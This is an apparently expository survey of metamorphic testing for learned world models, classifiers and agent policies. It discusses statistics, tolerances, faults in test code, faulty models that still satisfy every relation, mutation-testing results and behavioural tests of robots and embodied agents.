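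With classifiers, the tester can count answers. Rehman and Izurieta trained many networks to detect pneumonia, some on the original X-rays and others on altered ones, and compared how often each group gave each diagnosis. In their example, 5 of the 30 networks trained on the originals and 7 of the 30 trained on altered X-rays call an image normal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing only the majority answers would miss large changes. For example, if 16 of 30 networks in one group and all 30 in the other diagnosed pneumonia, the majority answer would be the same in both groups.

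Their seven relations together caught about 86% of the planted faults. The researchers retrained the network each time because those faults were in the training code. To test one finished world model, the tester repeats the generation without retraining the model.

A statistical test evaluates a collection of runs. *Testing Scientific Software*, a 2018 literature review, notes that such a test cannot determine whether a single test case passed or failed. A tester who finds a gap of 3.1 standard errors still does not know which of the thirty follow-up videos, if any, is wrong.

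### Large enough to matter

Statistical significance depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the difference. With 3,000 pairs of each kind instead of thirty, a gap of 0.8 cm would also be 3.1 standard errors. With five pairs, the original 8 cm gap would be only 1.3 standard errors. The 0.8 cm gap might be real but harmless, while the 8 cm gap might be a serious fault that the tester has too little data to confirm.

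The tester needs a tolerance based on the task. A robot placing a cup on a coaster can tolerate less error than one crossing a car park. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes methods that treat similar values as equal, but warns that what counts as similar depends on the context, so there is little general guidance. Tying the tolerance to the model's own average error, as DeepTest's λ does, makes the test most lenient for the least accurate model.

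The tester can compare a confidence interval directly with the tolerance. In the example, the 95% interval for the increase in average distance runs from about 3 to 13 cm. If the tester decided in advance to allow 2 cm, the whole interval is above the tolerance and the model violates the relation. If the tolerance is 15 cm, the whole interval is below it and the model satisfies the relation. If the tolerance is 5 cm, it falls inside the interval, so the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more runs.

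The number of runs can be planned. Guderlei and colleagues give a formula for the smallest difference that a test will reliably detect. For samples of equal size n with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it amounts to

√((s₁² + s₂²)/n) × (t₁ + t₂),

where t₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms and t₂ on the accepted rate of missed differences. With thirty pairs of each kind, 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the result is about 10 cm. A true gap of 8 cm would escape detection about one time in three. Detecting 5 cm reliably would take about 120 pairs of each kind.

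Testers must also decide how many passes are enough. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) describes an algorithm that generates follow-up inputs from a source input until enough have passed to support the claim that at least a chosen share of all such inputs would pass. In the simplest version of this calculation, 59 passes in a row support a share of 95%, because a program with a lower pass rate would pass 59 times in a row less than 5% of the time. Supporting a share of 99% takes 299 passes in a row. Both figures apply only to inputs that the tester generates in the same way.

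### A thousand tests of a correct model

A tester who runs 1,000 tests at the 1% level on a correct model should expect about ten false alarms and is almost certain to get at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A difference then counts only if its p-value is below 0.00001, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 1%. With thirty pairs of each kind, the gap would have to reach about 4.8 standard errors, so the 3.1 in the example would no longer count. The correction also makes real faults harder to detect.

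The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the average share of false alarms among the reported violations:

1. Choose a limit q, such as 10%.
2. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m.
4. Report the first k results as violations.

If the 50th smallest of 1,000 p-values is 0.005 and no larger one qualifies, the tester reports 50 violations and should expect about five or fewer of them to be false alarms. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones. It may not hold for tests that share source runs, but Bonferroni's correction works for those too.

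A third option is to repeat every flagged test with fresh runs. Of ten violations that arose by chance, on average only 0.1 would recur at the 1% level. This takes few extra runs, but if a test detects a real fault two times in three, the repeat will miss that fault a third of the time. Repetition also doesn't correct measurement bias. The vision program that places every cup 5 cm too far left would produce the same false alarm again.

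### Faults in the test code

The code that runs the tests can contain errors too. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) found an error in their own code for testing V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. They used IntPhys 2, a set of 506 video pairs in which one video shows a physically possible event and the other shows an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The correct answer for each pair is known, so this is ordinary testing against an oracle, and we can see exactly what the error did.

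V-JEPA 2 predicts each part of a video from earlier parts, and the test code rates the video with the lower average prediction error as more plausible. The faulty code included zeros used as padding in the average. Suppose the possible video has an error of 4 in every window and the impossible one has an error of 5. If the code adds one zero for every three real values of the impossible video, that video's average falls to 3.75, and the code wrongly rates it as more plausible.

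Huo and colleagues ran each pair under four settings, which varied how much of the video the model used for its predictions. Their procedure, TetraState, labels each pair by how many of the four verdicts are correct and treats a two–two split as inconclusive. Correcting the padding changed 11 of the 506 labels. Eight of those went from correct under all four settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse. Six pairs improved and five got worse, so accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points, from 48.3% to 48.5%.

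They found the fault by reading the code, and only afterwards showed that comparing labels would have revealed it. The fault would also have violated a simple metamorphic relation on the test code, because adding padding should not change a video's score. Testers can check their own code this way before using it on a model. Two copies of the same video should have a distance of zero, and shifting one copy by a known amount should give a distance of that amount.

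The four settings cannot replace repeated random runs, because each setting gives the same verdict every time and a setting that uses fewer frames may miss the impossible event. Agreement between settings is also poor evidence of accuracy. V-JEPA 2 gave the same verdict under all four settings for 394 pairs, and 204 of those verdicts were wrong.

A second change to the code, this time deliberate, altered how much earlier video the model used. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, although the number of correctly judged pairs fell from 228 to 226. This happened because accuracy was calculated only over conclusive pairs, and the number of those fell from 470 to 442.

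### Refusals, failed runs and unreadable outputs

Missing results can distort a metamorphic test in the same way, as the refusals in the chess study did. Huo and colleagues report inconclusive and failed tests separately and never count them as passes. The tester should settle the rest of the rules before seeing any results:

| What happens | What the tester does | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to answer | Checks that the input is valid and repeats the run | As a refusal, or as a violation if the relation makes both inputs equally answerable and the model keeps refusing only one |
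| The run crashes or exceeds the time limit | Repeats it a fixed number of times, with the same limit for source and follow-up inputs | As a failed run, or as a violation if only one of two equally demanding inputs keeps failing |
| The measuring program cannot read the output | Tries the program on real or simulated video of a similar scene | As unmeasured, with a note of whether the program could read the comparison video |

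The tester should also compare how often each problem occurs with source inputs and with follow-up inputs. If a model refuses 3 of 100 source inputs and 20 of 100 follow-up inputs that should be just as easy to answer, the difference is evidence of a fault, even if the relation holds for every pair in which the model answered both inputs.

The safest way to report the final violation rate is as a range. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, 70 satisfy the relation, 10 violate it and 20 are unmeasured. Leaving out the unmeasured pairs gives a rate of 12.5%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

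## How can a faulty model satisfy every relation?

A metamorphic relation compares a model's outputs with each other, so it misses any error that changes them all in a way that preserves the relation. Testing more inputs does not help, because the wrong outputs satisfy the relation for every input. In a small world, we can count exactly how much room for error a set of relations leaves.

### Ten numbers for 64 cells

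Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time on an 8 by 8 grid. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the task ends at any of the four central cells. Without discounting, the optimal value of a cell is minus the fewest steps to the centre, so values range from 0 at the centre to −6 in the corners. The grid's eight symmetries are four rotations (including the one by zero degrees) and four reflections. None of them changes the optimal value, so a tester can compare the estimate for each cell with the estimates for the cells it maps to.

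These relations compare only cells that the symmetries map to each other. Each diagonal cell belongs to a group of four and every other cell to a group of eight, so the 16 diagonal cells form 4 groups and the other 48 form 6. Estimates must be equal within each of these 10 groups, but the relations don't compare one group with another. Any ten numbers, one per group, therefore define a value estimate that passes all 448 comparisons (64 cells with seven images each), even if the numbers are wrong.

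For example, a network might learn the distance to the centre with the wrong sign, so that it gives 6 for the corners and 0 for the centre. An agent that moves towards the highest estimate would then walk away from the goal and into a corner, but the network would still pass every symmetry test. The estimates even satisfy the Bellman equation for the optimal value everywhere except the four corners. From every other cell outside the centre, the agent can step outwards to an estimate 1 higher, which cancels the penalty for the step.

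The same reasoning applies to any symmetry g. The estimate equals the correct value V⋆ plus an error e. Since V⋆(gs) = V⋆(s), the estimate satisfies the relation exactly when e(gs) = e(s). The tests therefore detect only errors that differ between s and gs. Random errors usually differ, but a systematic mistake, such as a reward with the wrong sign, often affects both states equally.

On a real table or road, the number of groups is infinite. A mirror relation pairs each state with just one other, so it leaves one free choice per pair.

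### Models that ignore or rescale their actions

A model that ignores the action and always returns the current state s satisfies the null, inverse and composition relations. It also satisfies the mirror relation, because f(gs, ga) = gs = g f(s, a). It satisfies monotonicity because it predicts that harder and softer pushes both move the object zero metres, and it keeps energy constant because the state never changes.

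This model is the extreme case of a wider family. Let s be a robot's position, let a be a commanded displacement, and suppose the model predicts

f(s, a) = s + ca

for some constant c. Two moves in a row give s + ca₁ + ca₂, and the combined move gives s + c(a₁ + a₂), which is the same. The null and inverse relations hold as well, whatever c is. The correct model has c = 1 and the unresponsive one has c = 0. A model with c = 0.5 moves the robot half as far as commanded, and one with c = −1 moves it backwards. All of them pass.

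Adding turns to the test does not expose a scaling error. If the model gets the angles right and multiplies every distance by c, its predicted poses still combine correctly. A model that swaps left and right in every command also passes, even on the mirror relation. Given the command "left", it predicts a move to the right. In the mirrored room the command becomes "right", and it predicts a move to the left, which is the mirror image of its first prediction.

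These errors matter to a planner. With c = 0.5, it would command a 2 m move to cover 1 m, and the real robot would overshoot by a metre. Milder unresponsiveness occurs in practice. Matrix-Game 2.0 had the better first-person score in MIND's out-and-back test, although it followed only half of its instructions on one path.

### The wrong gravity

A model can respond to every action and still have a physical constant wrong. If its gravity is half the true value, a ball dropped from 1 m takes 0.64 seconds to land instead of 0.45. When the tester moves the ball sideways, turns the room about a vertical axis or mirrors it left to right, the predicted fall still changes as the relation requires. The model also correctly predicts that a higher drop takes longer, and that a fall from four times the height takes twice as long, because the fall time is √(2h/g) and that ratio is the same for every g.

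The relations follow from the form of the equation, which is the same for any value of g. They can therefore show that a model has the right form, but not that it has the right value of g.

An energy check misses this fault if the tester calculates the energy with the model's own value of g, because the total stays constant. If the tester uses 9.81 m/s² instead, the falling ball gains only half the kinetic energy it should, and the check catches the fault. The tester has then added a measured fact about the world, which the symmetries do not contain.

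### What seeded faults show about classifiers

These examples prove that the relations miss some faults, but they do not show how common such faults are. Software testers estimate this by planting faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The relations detect a mutant if it violates at least one relation that the original program satisfies.

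Much of this work concerns classifiers. In *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing*, Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) categorized relations for machine-learning programs and used them to find defects. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) describes six simple kinds of relation: adding a constant to the data, multiplying by a constant, shuffling the order, reversing it, removing data and adding data.

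Three later studies measured detection rates. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) tested two classifiers from Weka, an open-source machine-learning library. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new example the most common label among the training examples closest to it, and the naive Bayes classifier calculates the probability of each label. *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (Saha and Kanewala, 2019) tested the same nearest-neighbour program with the same eleven relations but many more mutants. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) tested a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, and a deep network called ResNet.

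| Study | Program | Mutants | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Nearest neighbours | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Xie and colleagues | Naive Bayes | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Dwarakanath and colleagues | Support vector machine | 12 | 12 (100%) |
| Dwarakanath and colleagues | ResNet | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Saha and Kanewala | Nearest neighbours | 709 | 105 (15%) |

*Measuring Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations for Image Processing Using Mutation Testing* cites a detection rate of up to 90% from earlier work on a program that finds edges in images.

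The relations caught faults that an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss. One nearest-neighbour mutant kept only the last feature's difference instead of adding up the differences for all features. Its error rate on the easiest data was 1.55%, which would look excellent without the correct program's 0.06% for comparison. Six of the relations exposed the fault, including the one that shuffles the order of the features. Another mutant had the same error rates as the correct program on all three kinds of data, but violated two relations in 3% to 5% of tests.

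### Why the detection rates differ so much

The perfect score for the support vector machine comes from mutants that were nearly identical. Dwarakanath and colleagues used six mutants and counted each one twice, once for each of two versions of the program. All six read the label from the wrong column of the data file. Shuffling the features changes what is in that column, so this one relation caught every mutant. The paper's overall rate of 71% averages these twelve near-copies with the more varied faults in ResNet.

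Four of the eight mutants that escaped in ResNet had changed the network's architecture. One of them gave the network more adjustable numbers than its designers intended. The relations required a network to reach about the same test loss (a measure of its errors) if the researchers rotated all the images or reordered the colour channels before training. A slightly larger network satisfies this requirement as well as the intended one does. As with the wrong gravity, the relations hold for a whole family of networks, including the mutant.

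The gap between 79% and 15% is more puzzling, since the program and the relations were the same. Saha and Kanewala think the earlier mutants were a poor sample of possible faults, because Xie and colleagues used only selected kinds of change. Leaving out three mutants whose altered code never ran would raise the earlier rate to 19 out of 21, or 90%.

The number of test inputs also differed, though this explains little. Xie and colleagues used 300 random inputs for each relation, while Saha and Kanewala describe using 10. Fewer inputs are more likely to miss faults that rarely cause a violation, and across all the nearest-neighbour mutants an average pair of inputs revealed a violation only 3.65% of the time. But at their published violation rates, about 17 of the 19 detected mutants would still have been caught with ten inputs per relation.

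The 15% figure is also doubtful. In a separate comparison, Saha and Kanewala report detection rates of 43.6% for 100 randomly chosen mutants from one tool and 35.1% for 100 from another. Those samples would account for about 79 of the 105 detections, leaving 26 among the other 509 mutants, a rate of 5%. Random samples should not differ that much from the rest. Saha and Kanewala also report that the rate fell as they used more mutants, but a larger random sample should make the rate more precise, not lower. The result is good evidence that 79% was too optimistic for this program, but the true rate could be well above 15%.

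Detection also depends on where the fault is in the program. Rescaling the features caught none of the nearest-neighbour mutants but 18 of the naive Bayes mutants, probably because Weka's nearest-neighbour code puts all features on a common scale before it measures distances. The source and follow-up inputs are then nearly identical when they reach most of the code, so a fault there affects both equally.

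All these mutants are errors in human-written code. A world model can learn the wrong gravity from its data even if its code is correct, so these percentages don't estimate what share of a world model's faults the relations would find.

### How many relations are enough?

A small set of relations can sometimes detect faults almost as well as an oracle. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) gave computer science students three hours of training and asked them to write relations for five short Java programs. The students produced 99 valid relations, which exposed three real faults in two of the programs.

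The researchers then planted faults and calculated

(M − C)/(O − C),

where M is the number of mutants that the relations detected, C is the number that random inputs exposed by making the program crash, and O is the number that an oracle detected. The score is 0 if the relations add nothing to crashes and 1 if they match the oracle. On average, three to six relations were enough to score 0.9, depending on the program.

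Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scored below 0.1. Four people with experience of metamorphic testing grouped the relations by similarity. Overall, relations chosen from different groups detected more mutants than the same number chosen at random, and the results varied less.

One of the five programs finds nearest neighbours, and its 16 relations together scored 0.96, compared with 15% for Weka's classifier. Two differences help explain the gap. The 0.96 leaves out mutants that an oracle using random inputs would also have missed. The smaller program also returns the neighbours themselves, while Weka's classifier returns only a label, which often stays the same when one neighbour is wrong.

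Liu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a few relations might be enough. Suppose a program should compute one polynomial but computes another. Two different polynomials of degree n or less agree at no more than n points, so a few randomly chosen points will almost certainly reveal the difference. Liu and colleagues treat each known point on the correct curve as similar to a metamorphic relation.

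A metamorphic relation tells the tester less than a known point would, because a known point is a correct answer and the tester has none. Suppose the correct function is x². The relation f(−x) = f(x) is true, but 3x² + 7 also satisfies it at every point, so even a million tests would not reveal the error. Adding the relation f(2x) = 4f(x) rules out 3x² + 7 but still allows 3x². Among polynomials, only multiples of x² satisfy this second relation, so it makes the first redundant, and a single known value, f(1) = 1, is then enough to determine the function.

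### Choosing relations that differ

The number of relations in a set is therefore a poor measure of how well the set finds faults. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) proposes counting the code that runs for one input of a pair but not for the other. Its example is a program that computes the difference between two numbers but wrongly adds 1 when the second number is larger. Adding the same constant to both numbers should not change the answer. The program returns 2 for 2 and 3, and also for 12 and 13, so this relation holds. Swapping the numbers should not change the answer either, but the program returns 1 for 3 and 2. The swap exposes the fault because the two runs use different code.

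The measure works well on real software. For 50 of the 64 bugs that metamorphic tests had found in database engines, compilers and constraint solvers, the code it counted overlapped with the repair. When Ba and colleagues used it to generate database tests, they found 41% more bugs than with ordinary code coverage. They also give a counterexample, a one-line program that fails on very large numbers although every input runs the same code.

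A typical neural network resembles that one-line program because it performs the same operations for every input, and what it computes depends on its learned numbers. In *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization*, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2022) note that a single input can cover all the code of a machine-learning program, so they rank relations by how much the follow-up data differ from the source data, for example in their spread or in how they cluster. This ranking detected up to 40% more mutants than ranking by code coverage. But a large change in the data does not guarantee a strong test, since turning a grid upside down moves every cell and still leaves the ten free numbers.

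*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead requires each source input to take part in at least k relations that require different kinds of relationship between the outputs. The grid's symmetries all require equal outputs, so together they count as one. In experiments on seven programs, test sets that scored higher on this measure usually found more faults. The paper does not define a complete set of relations, because nobody can list every property that a correct program must have. A high k can also be misleading, since the unresponsive model satisfies both equalities and "at least as far" relations.

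### When a relation becomes part of the training

Developers can also use relations to improve a model. In *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) trained a network to read handwritten digits. They kept the number of training images constant but replaced some with rotated, shifted, rescaled, mirrored or distorted copies of others. Each of the five changes produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy on new images. The settings varied between changes, with 3% altered images for one and 25% for another, so the experiment shows only that relations can help under some conditions. For the navigation models described earlier, training on the relations reduced the average violation by about 13%.

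A developer can go further and build the relation into the model. On the 8 by 8 grid, take any value network V and replace its estimate with the average over the eight symmetries:

V̄(s) = (1/8) × Σ V(gs).

The new estimate satisfies every symmetry relation exactly, even if V is an untrained network full of random numbers.

The averaging can greatly reduce the error. Suppose the errors of V are independent from cell to cell, with mean zero and the same variance σ². Averaging over a group of n cells reduces the variance to σ²/n, so the whole group contributes as much squared error as one cell did before. With ten groups instead of 64 cells, the mean squared error falls to 10/64, or about 16%, of its original size. But the estimate with the wrong sign was already symmetrical, so averaging does not change it.

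Passing a test is evidence for a model only if a faulty model would probably have failed. A network could fail this test by giving different estimates for a cell and its images, but once those estimates are averaged, every network passes and the test checks only the averaging code. Training with a penalty for violations also makes passing less informative, though to a lesser degree. The relation may still be informative far from the training data, where the penalty had less influence.

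Building a false relation into the model is worse, because it creates errors that the test cannot detect. If an obstacle makes the true values of two mirrored cells −4 and −6, a symmetrical model has to give both cells the same value. The best compromise is −5, which passes the test even though it is wrong for both cells.

Dwarakanath and colleagues avoided this loss of independence by training one network on the original images and separate networks on altered versions. No training set contained both an image and its altered copy, so the networks' results could still differ. This method tests the training program, though, and requires many training runs. The study needed 163 days of computing time.

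### Held-out relations

It takes less work to train on some relations and keep others for testing. The held-out relations must not follow from the ones used in training. For instance, the null and composition relations together imply the inverse relation, so an inverse test adds little for a model trained on both.

On the grid, a test can easily look independent when it is not. If the developer trains on one quarter turn and one reflection, each of the five other rotations and reflections available to the tester is a combination of those two, so a model that fully satisfies the two satisfies them all. If the developer trains only on the quarter turn, the tester can still use the reflections. Rotations alone sort the cells into 16 groups of four. The reflections then require the two groups in each of six pairs to have equal values, and a model could fail any of these six conditions.

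Even an independent relation becomes a less useful test if developers keep choosing the model that does best on it. A model that passes the held-out reflections also still has ten free numbers.

### Closing the remaining gaps

The unresponsive model fails if the tester requires different actions to have different effects. In open space, for example, commands to go left and right should lead to positions at least some minimum distance apart. If the positions only had to differ, a model that predicts a hundredth of the commanded movement would pass. The relation is false where the actions have the same effect, such as when the robot is boxed in. A model that swaps left and right can still satisfy the relation unless the tester specifies which position should be on which side.

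By seeding faults, a tester can find where a set of relations is weak before relying on it. A learned model has no line of code for gravity that the tester could alter, but the tester can halve every action before passing it to the model, or freeze the model's output. Halving the actions of a correct model would show that the null, inverse and composition relations cannot detect errors of scale. The detection rate depends on which faults the tester chooses, as the range from 15% to 100% for classifiers shows, so a high rate for frozen and rescaled models is no evidence that the relations would detect a fault the tester did not think of.

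Testers can catch errors that the relations miss by measuring some of the true values, called anchor measurements. On the grid, measuring one value from each of the ten groups determines all 64 values. If the tester measures only six groups, the values in the other four remain unchecked. This method also requires the relations to be true. If a wall breaks the symmetry, a correct measurement on one side gives the wrong value for the other.

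For a robot in open space, one measured move is enough to find c if the error is the same for every distance. One timed fall likewise exposes a model whose only fault is using half the true gravity. But a model with too much gravity and too much air resistance could match that one fall exactly. A second drop from a greater height would separate the two errors, because air resistance has more effect on a longer fall.

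## Do violations matter for what the agent does?

A violation proves that a model is wrong somewhere, but an agent can act well on predictions that are mostly wrong. It can also act badly because of an error so rare that testing never finds it.

### Wrong about the world, right about the choice

Suppose a robot has to get back to its charger and can take either of two corridors. Corridor A ends 5 m east of the charger and corridor B ends 8 m east. The robot's world model gets both distances right but puts both exits to the west. If the value of a position is minus its distance from the charger, the two exits still get the correct estimates of −5 and −8. The robot therefore rightly takes A, although the predicted positions are off by 10 m and 16 m.

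A mirror test would catch this error. If the tester swaps east and west, the model's predictions should switch sides too. A model that puts every exit to the west makes the same predictions as before, so it violates the relation by at least 10 m. This violation doesn't affect the robot's choice.

Grimm and colleagues described this kind of model in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A model is value equivalent to the world, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions v, if

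E_model[r + γv(s′)] = E_world[r + γv(s′)]

for every policy and every v in those sets. The robot's model passes if the only v is minus the distance to the charger. Now add a second goal, a door 10 m east of the charger. Corridor A really ends 5 m from the door and B ends 2 m from it, so the robot should take B. The model puts the exits 15 m and 18 m from the door, and the robot takes A.

Each policy or value function added to the sets rules out more models, until only a correct model of the world is left. So a violation that is harmless in a robot with one job can be serious in a robot with many.

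MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known agent with a model of this kind. Its developers trained the model to predict rewards, values and moves, and did not require its latent states to match what happens on the screen. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the latent states MuZero's dynamics network predicts can drift from those its encoder produces from real observations. A tester who compared the two sets of states would report violations even where the agent plays well.

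*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had trained on, which limited how much planning could improve the agent's play. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because its learned policy steers it towards familiar actions. A planner without that guidance would rely on the model in situations where its value estimates are wrong.

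### Planners seek out errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because the model overestimates its value. Suppose ten plans are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is 0, but the highest of the ten is about 1.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, it is about 3.9. That number of plans is realistic. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, the announcement of a benchmark for world models, gives a figure of around 10,000 imagined rollouts per step for a sampling-based planner. Similar plans share errors, so the real effect is usually smaller, but a wider search still gives the planner more chances to find an overestimated plan.

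This is why an average violation rate can understate the danger. Suppose that in one plan out of 1,000, the model predicts that the robot will pass through a wall and reach the goal early. A tester who tries 200 random plans has an 82% chance of missing the fault. A planner that considers 10,000 random plans will almost certainly find it, and will choose it because no valid route is as short. The violation rate is 0.1% for random plans and close to 100% for the plans the robot carries out. Rates measured on recorded action sequences, like those for the navigation models, are a poor guide to this risk. The tester should also run the relations on the plans the planner selects.

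The opposite can happen when an agent learns its policy inside the world model. Reka points out that such an agent can learn to avoid situations the model gets wrong, so its reward stays high even though the dynamics are unreliable. Violations in those situations would then have little effect until something forces the agent into one.

### Failing the easier version

Testing the agent's behaviour directly avoids the question of which model errors matter, but bad outcomes are not always the agent's fault. If a lorry swerves into a car's lane at the last moment, perhaps no driver could have avoided the crash.

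Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), count a failure as avoidable if the policy fails from one state but succeeds from a harder version of it. For example, a car that gets through heavy traffic should also get through the same traffic with one car removed. Let P(s) be the probability that the policy fails from state s, and P⋆(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If t is easier than s, then P⋆(t) ≤ P⋆(s). If the policy nevertheless fails more often from t, then

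P⋆(t) ≤ P⋆(s) ≤ P(s) < P(t),

so some other policy would do better from t.

The argument requires t to be easier than s in the sense that every policy for s has a counterpart for t that succeeds whenever the first one does, given the same random events. The tester also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and repeat those events. The difference between s and t should be small, because a policy that succeeds from a hard state will rarely fail from a much easier one.

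Eniser and colleagues tested trained policies in three games. They made states harder by adding a car to a two-lane highway, raising the ground under a lunar lander, or roughening the terrain for a two-legged robot. For each failure, they tried up to 500 harder versions. In the highway game they could also calculate exactly which failures were avoidable:

| Highway game | Truly avoidable | Found by the relation |
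|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of random events per state | 79.8 | 71.2 (89%) |
| Failure probability, estimated from 50 runs | 588.7 | 553.2 (94%) |

These are averages over eight runs of the whole test. A simpler relation, which required the policy to choose the same action in the harder and easier states, found only 40.3 of the 79.8.

In the lunar lander game, a search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have produced false alarms at least half the time. The relation can also produce some false alarms when it uses only one set of random events, because a sensible decision can fail through bad luck. Eniser and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities for the lunar lander and confirmed 98% of the relation's reports.

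That check assumes that the supposedly easier states really are easier. This is clear in the highway game, because the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. In real traffic, removing a car might lead another driver to speed up into the gap. Smoother ground is plausibly easier for a walking robot, but this is harder to prove.

The assumption looks weaker in a later use of the method. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, and reduced the pole's angle from the vertical to make states easier. The policy failed the supposedly easier version in more than 100 cases. But if the pole leans left and is swinging back to the right, standing it upright without changing its speed makes it immediately start falling to the right, which may be harder to correct. Some of these failures could therefore be false alarms.

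*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to compute which states are easier, so testers don't have to guess. The method covers classical planning, in which a formal description lists every action and its exact effects. From this description, a program can work out that state t is at least as easy as state s if every action available in s has a matching action in t, and the resulting states match in the same way.

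They use these comparisons in two ways. The first is to alter a state to create another that it can be compared with. The second is to record the most steps an ideal plan from each state could need. If the policy solved state s in 12 steps and state t is easier, an ideal plan from t needs at most 12, so the policy has made a mistake if it takes 15. In their experiments on neural-network policies, these tests found faults much faster than searching for better plans did, and combining the two approaches was almost always best. The method doesn't carry over directly to a robot with a learned world model, because nobody has an exact list of what the robot's actions do.

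### Robots that follow instructions

Specifying how behaviour should change is harder when the robot's input is a camera image and a sentence. Valle and colleagues used five relations, including the one described earlier for moving a target object. Replacing a verb with a synonym, adding an irrelevant object or changing the brightness should leave the arm's path about the same, while moving the target or negating the instruction should change it. They tested five vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, on four tasks with two simulated robots.

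The test began with 1,864 runs in which the robot had completed its task, and each relation produced one follow-up, for 9,320 pairs. An ordinary check also recorded whether the robot completed the task in the follow-up. The published counts make it possible to work out whether violations and task failures went together. (One count appears as 8,882, but must be 882 to match the paper's total.)

| Tolerance | Pairs that violated a relation | Task failures among the violations | Task failures among the other pairs |
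|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 (77%) | 51% | 30% |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 (48%) | 56% | 37% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 (25%) | 62% | 41% |

Runs with a violation were considerably more likely to fail the task at every tolerance. This is some of the best evidence that violations matter for behaviour, though even at the loosest tolerance almost two fifths of the violations occurred in successful runs, some of which may still have been poor. When two experts described 192 of the failures, the ones found by the relations more often involved unsteady movements, collisions or needlessly long paths, which a check of the final result can miss.

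The violation rates themselves mean little. Valle and colleagues set the three tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so about 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs were bound to exceed them.

The 46% of follow-ups that failed the task are also hard to interpret. Every source run succeeded, and a robot that succeeds only some of the time would fail some repeats even if the inputs stayed the same. Rerunning the original inputs would show how many failures to expect by chance.

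Valle and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate. One relation probably produced many false alarms, because its "irrelevant" object was only 10 cm from the target and a careful robot might well take a different path to avoid it. At the loosest tolerance, this relation had the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

### When a detour is quicker

An agent can also complete a task inefficiently. In one example from *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet in a simulated house, but only 113 in total when the researchers first sent it towards something else.

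They used four relations, each requiring that a change should not make the task quicker. These are the average violation rates for four planners:

| Change | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Start by heading for a different object | 33.6% |
| Replace one action halfway through | 20.3% |
| Narrow the camera's field of view | 36.9% |
| Change materials or lighting | 37.0% |

The overall average was 31.9%, against 27.3% for the best of six other methods. Wu and colleagues do not measure false alarms. There are few by their definition, because they call a plan non-optimal if any shorter plan exists, and each violation produces one. But the agent has to search for the object, and even a good searcher can be unlucky. Suppose a pillow is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, each 10 steps away in opposite directions. The best searcher picks the wrong room half the time and then needs 30 steps.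 Going to the other room first would have taken only 10, so the plan counts as non-optimal even though the decision was as good as any.

Narrowing the camera's view doesn't always make the task harder either. The researchers attribute one violation to the target filling more of the narrower picture, which made it easier to recognise. If so, the relation would be false even for an ideal agent.

The result for materials and lighting is better evidence that the agent is inconsistent than that it is inefficient. The test counts a violation only when the follow-up path is shorter than the source path. If cosmetic changes are as likely to lengthen a path as to shorten it, they changed the path's length in about three quarters of the tests. Some of these changes could be run-to-run variation.

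### Relations that assume the agent is right

*MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. Some of its nine relations require that a slightly different starting state lead to a similar first action or a similar ending. Others require that two runs from the same start produce similar states or rewards. The last requires that a longer run earn more reward than a shorter one.

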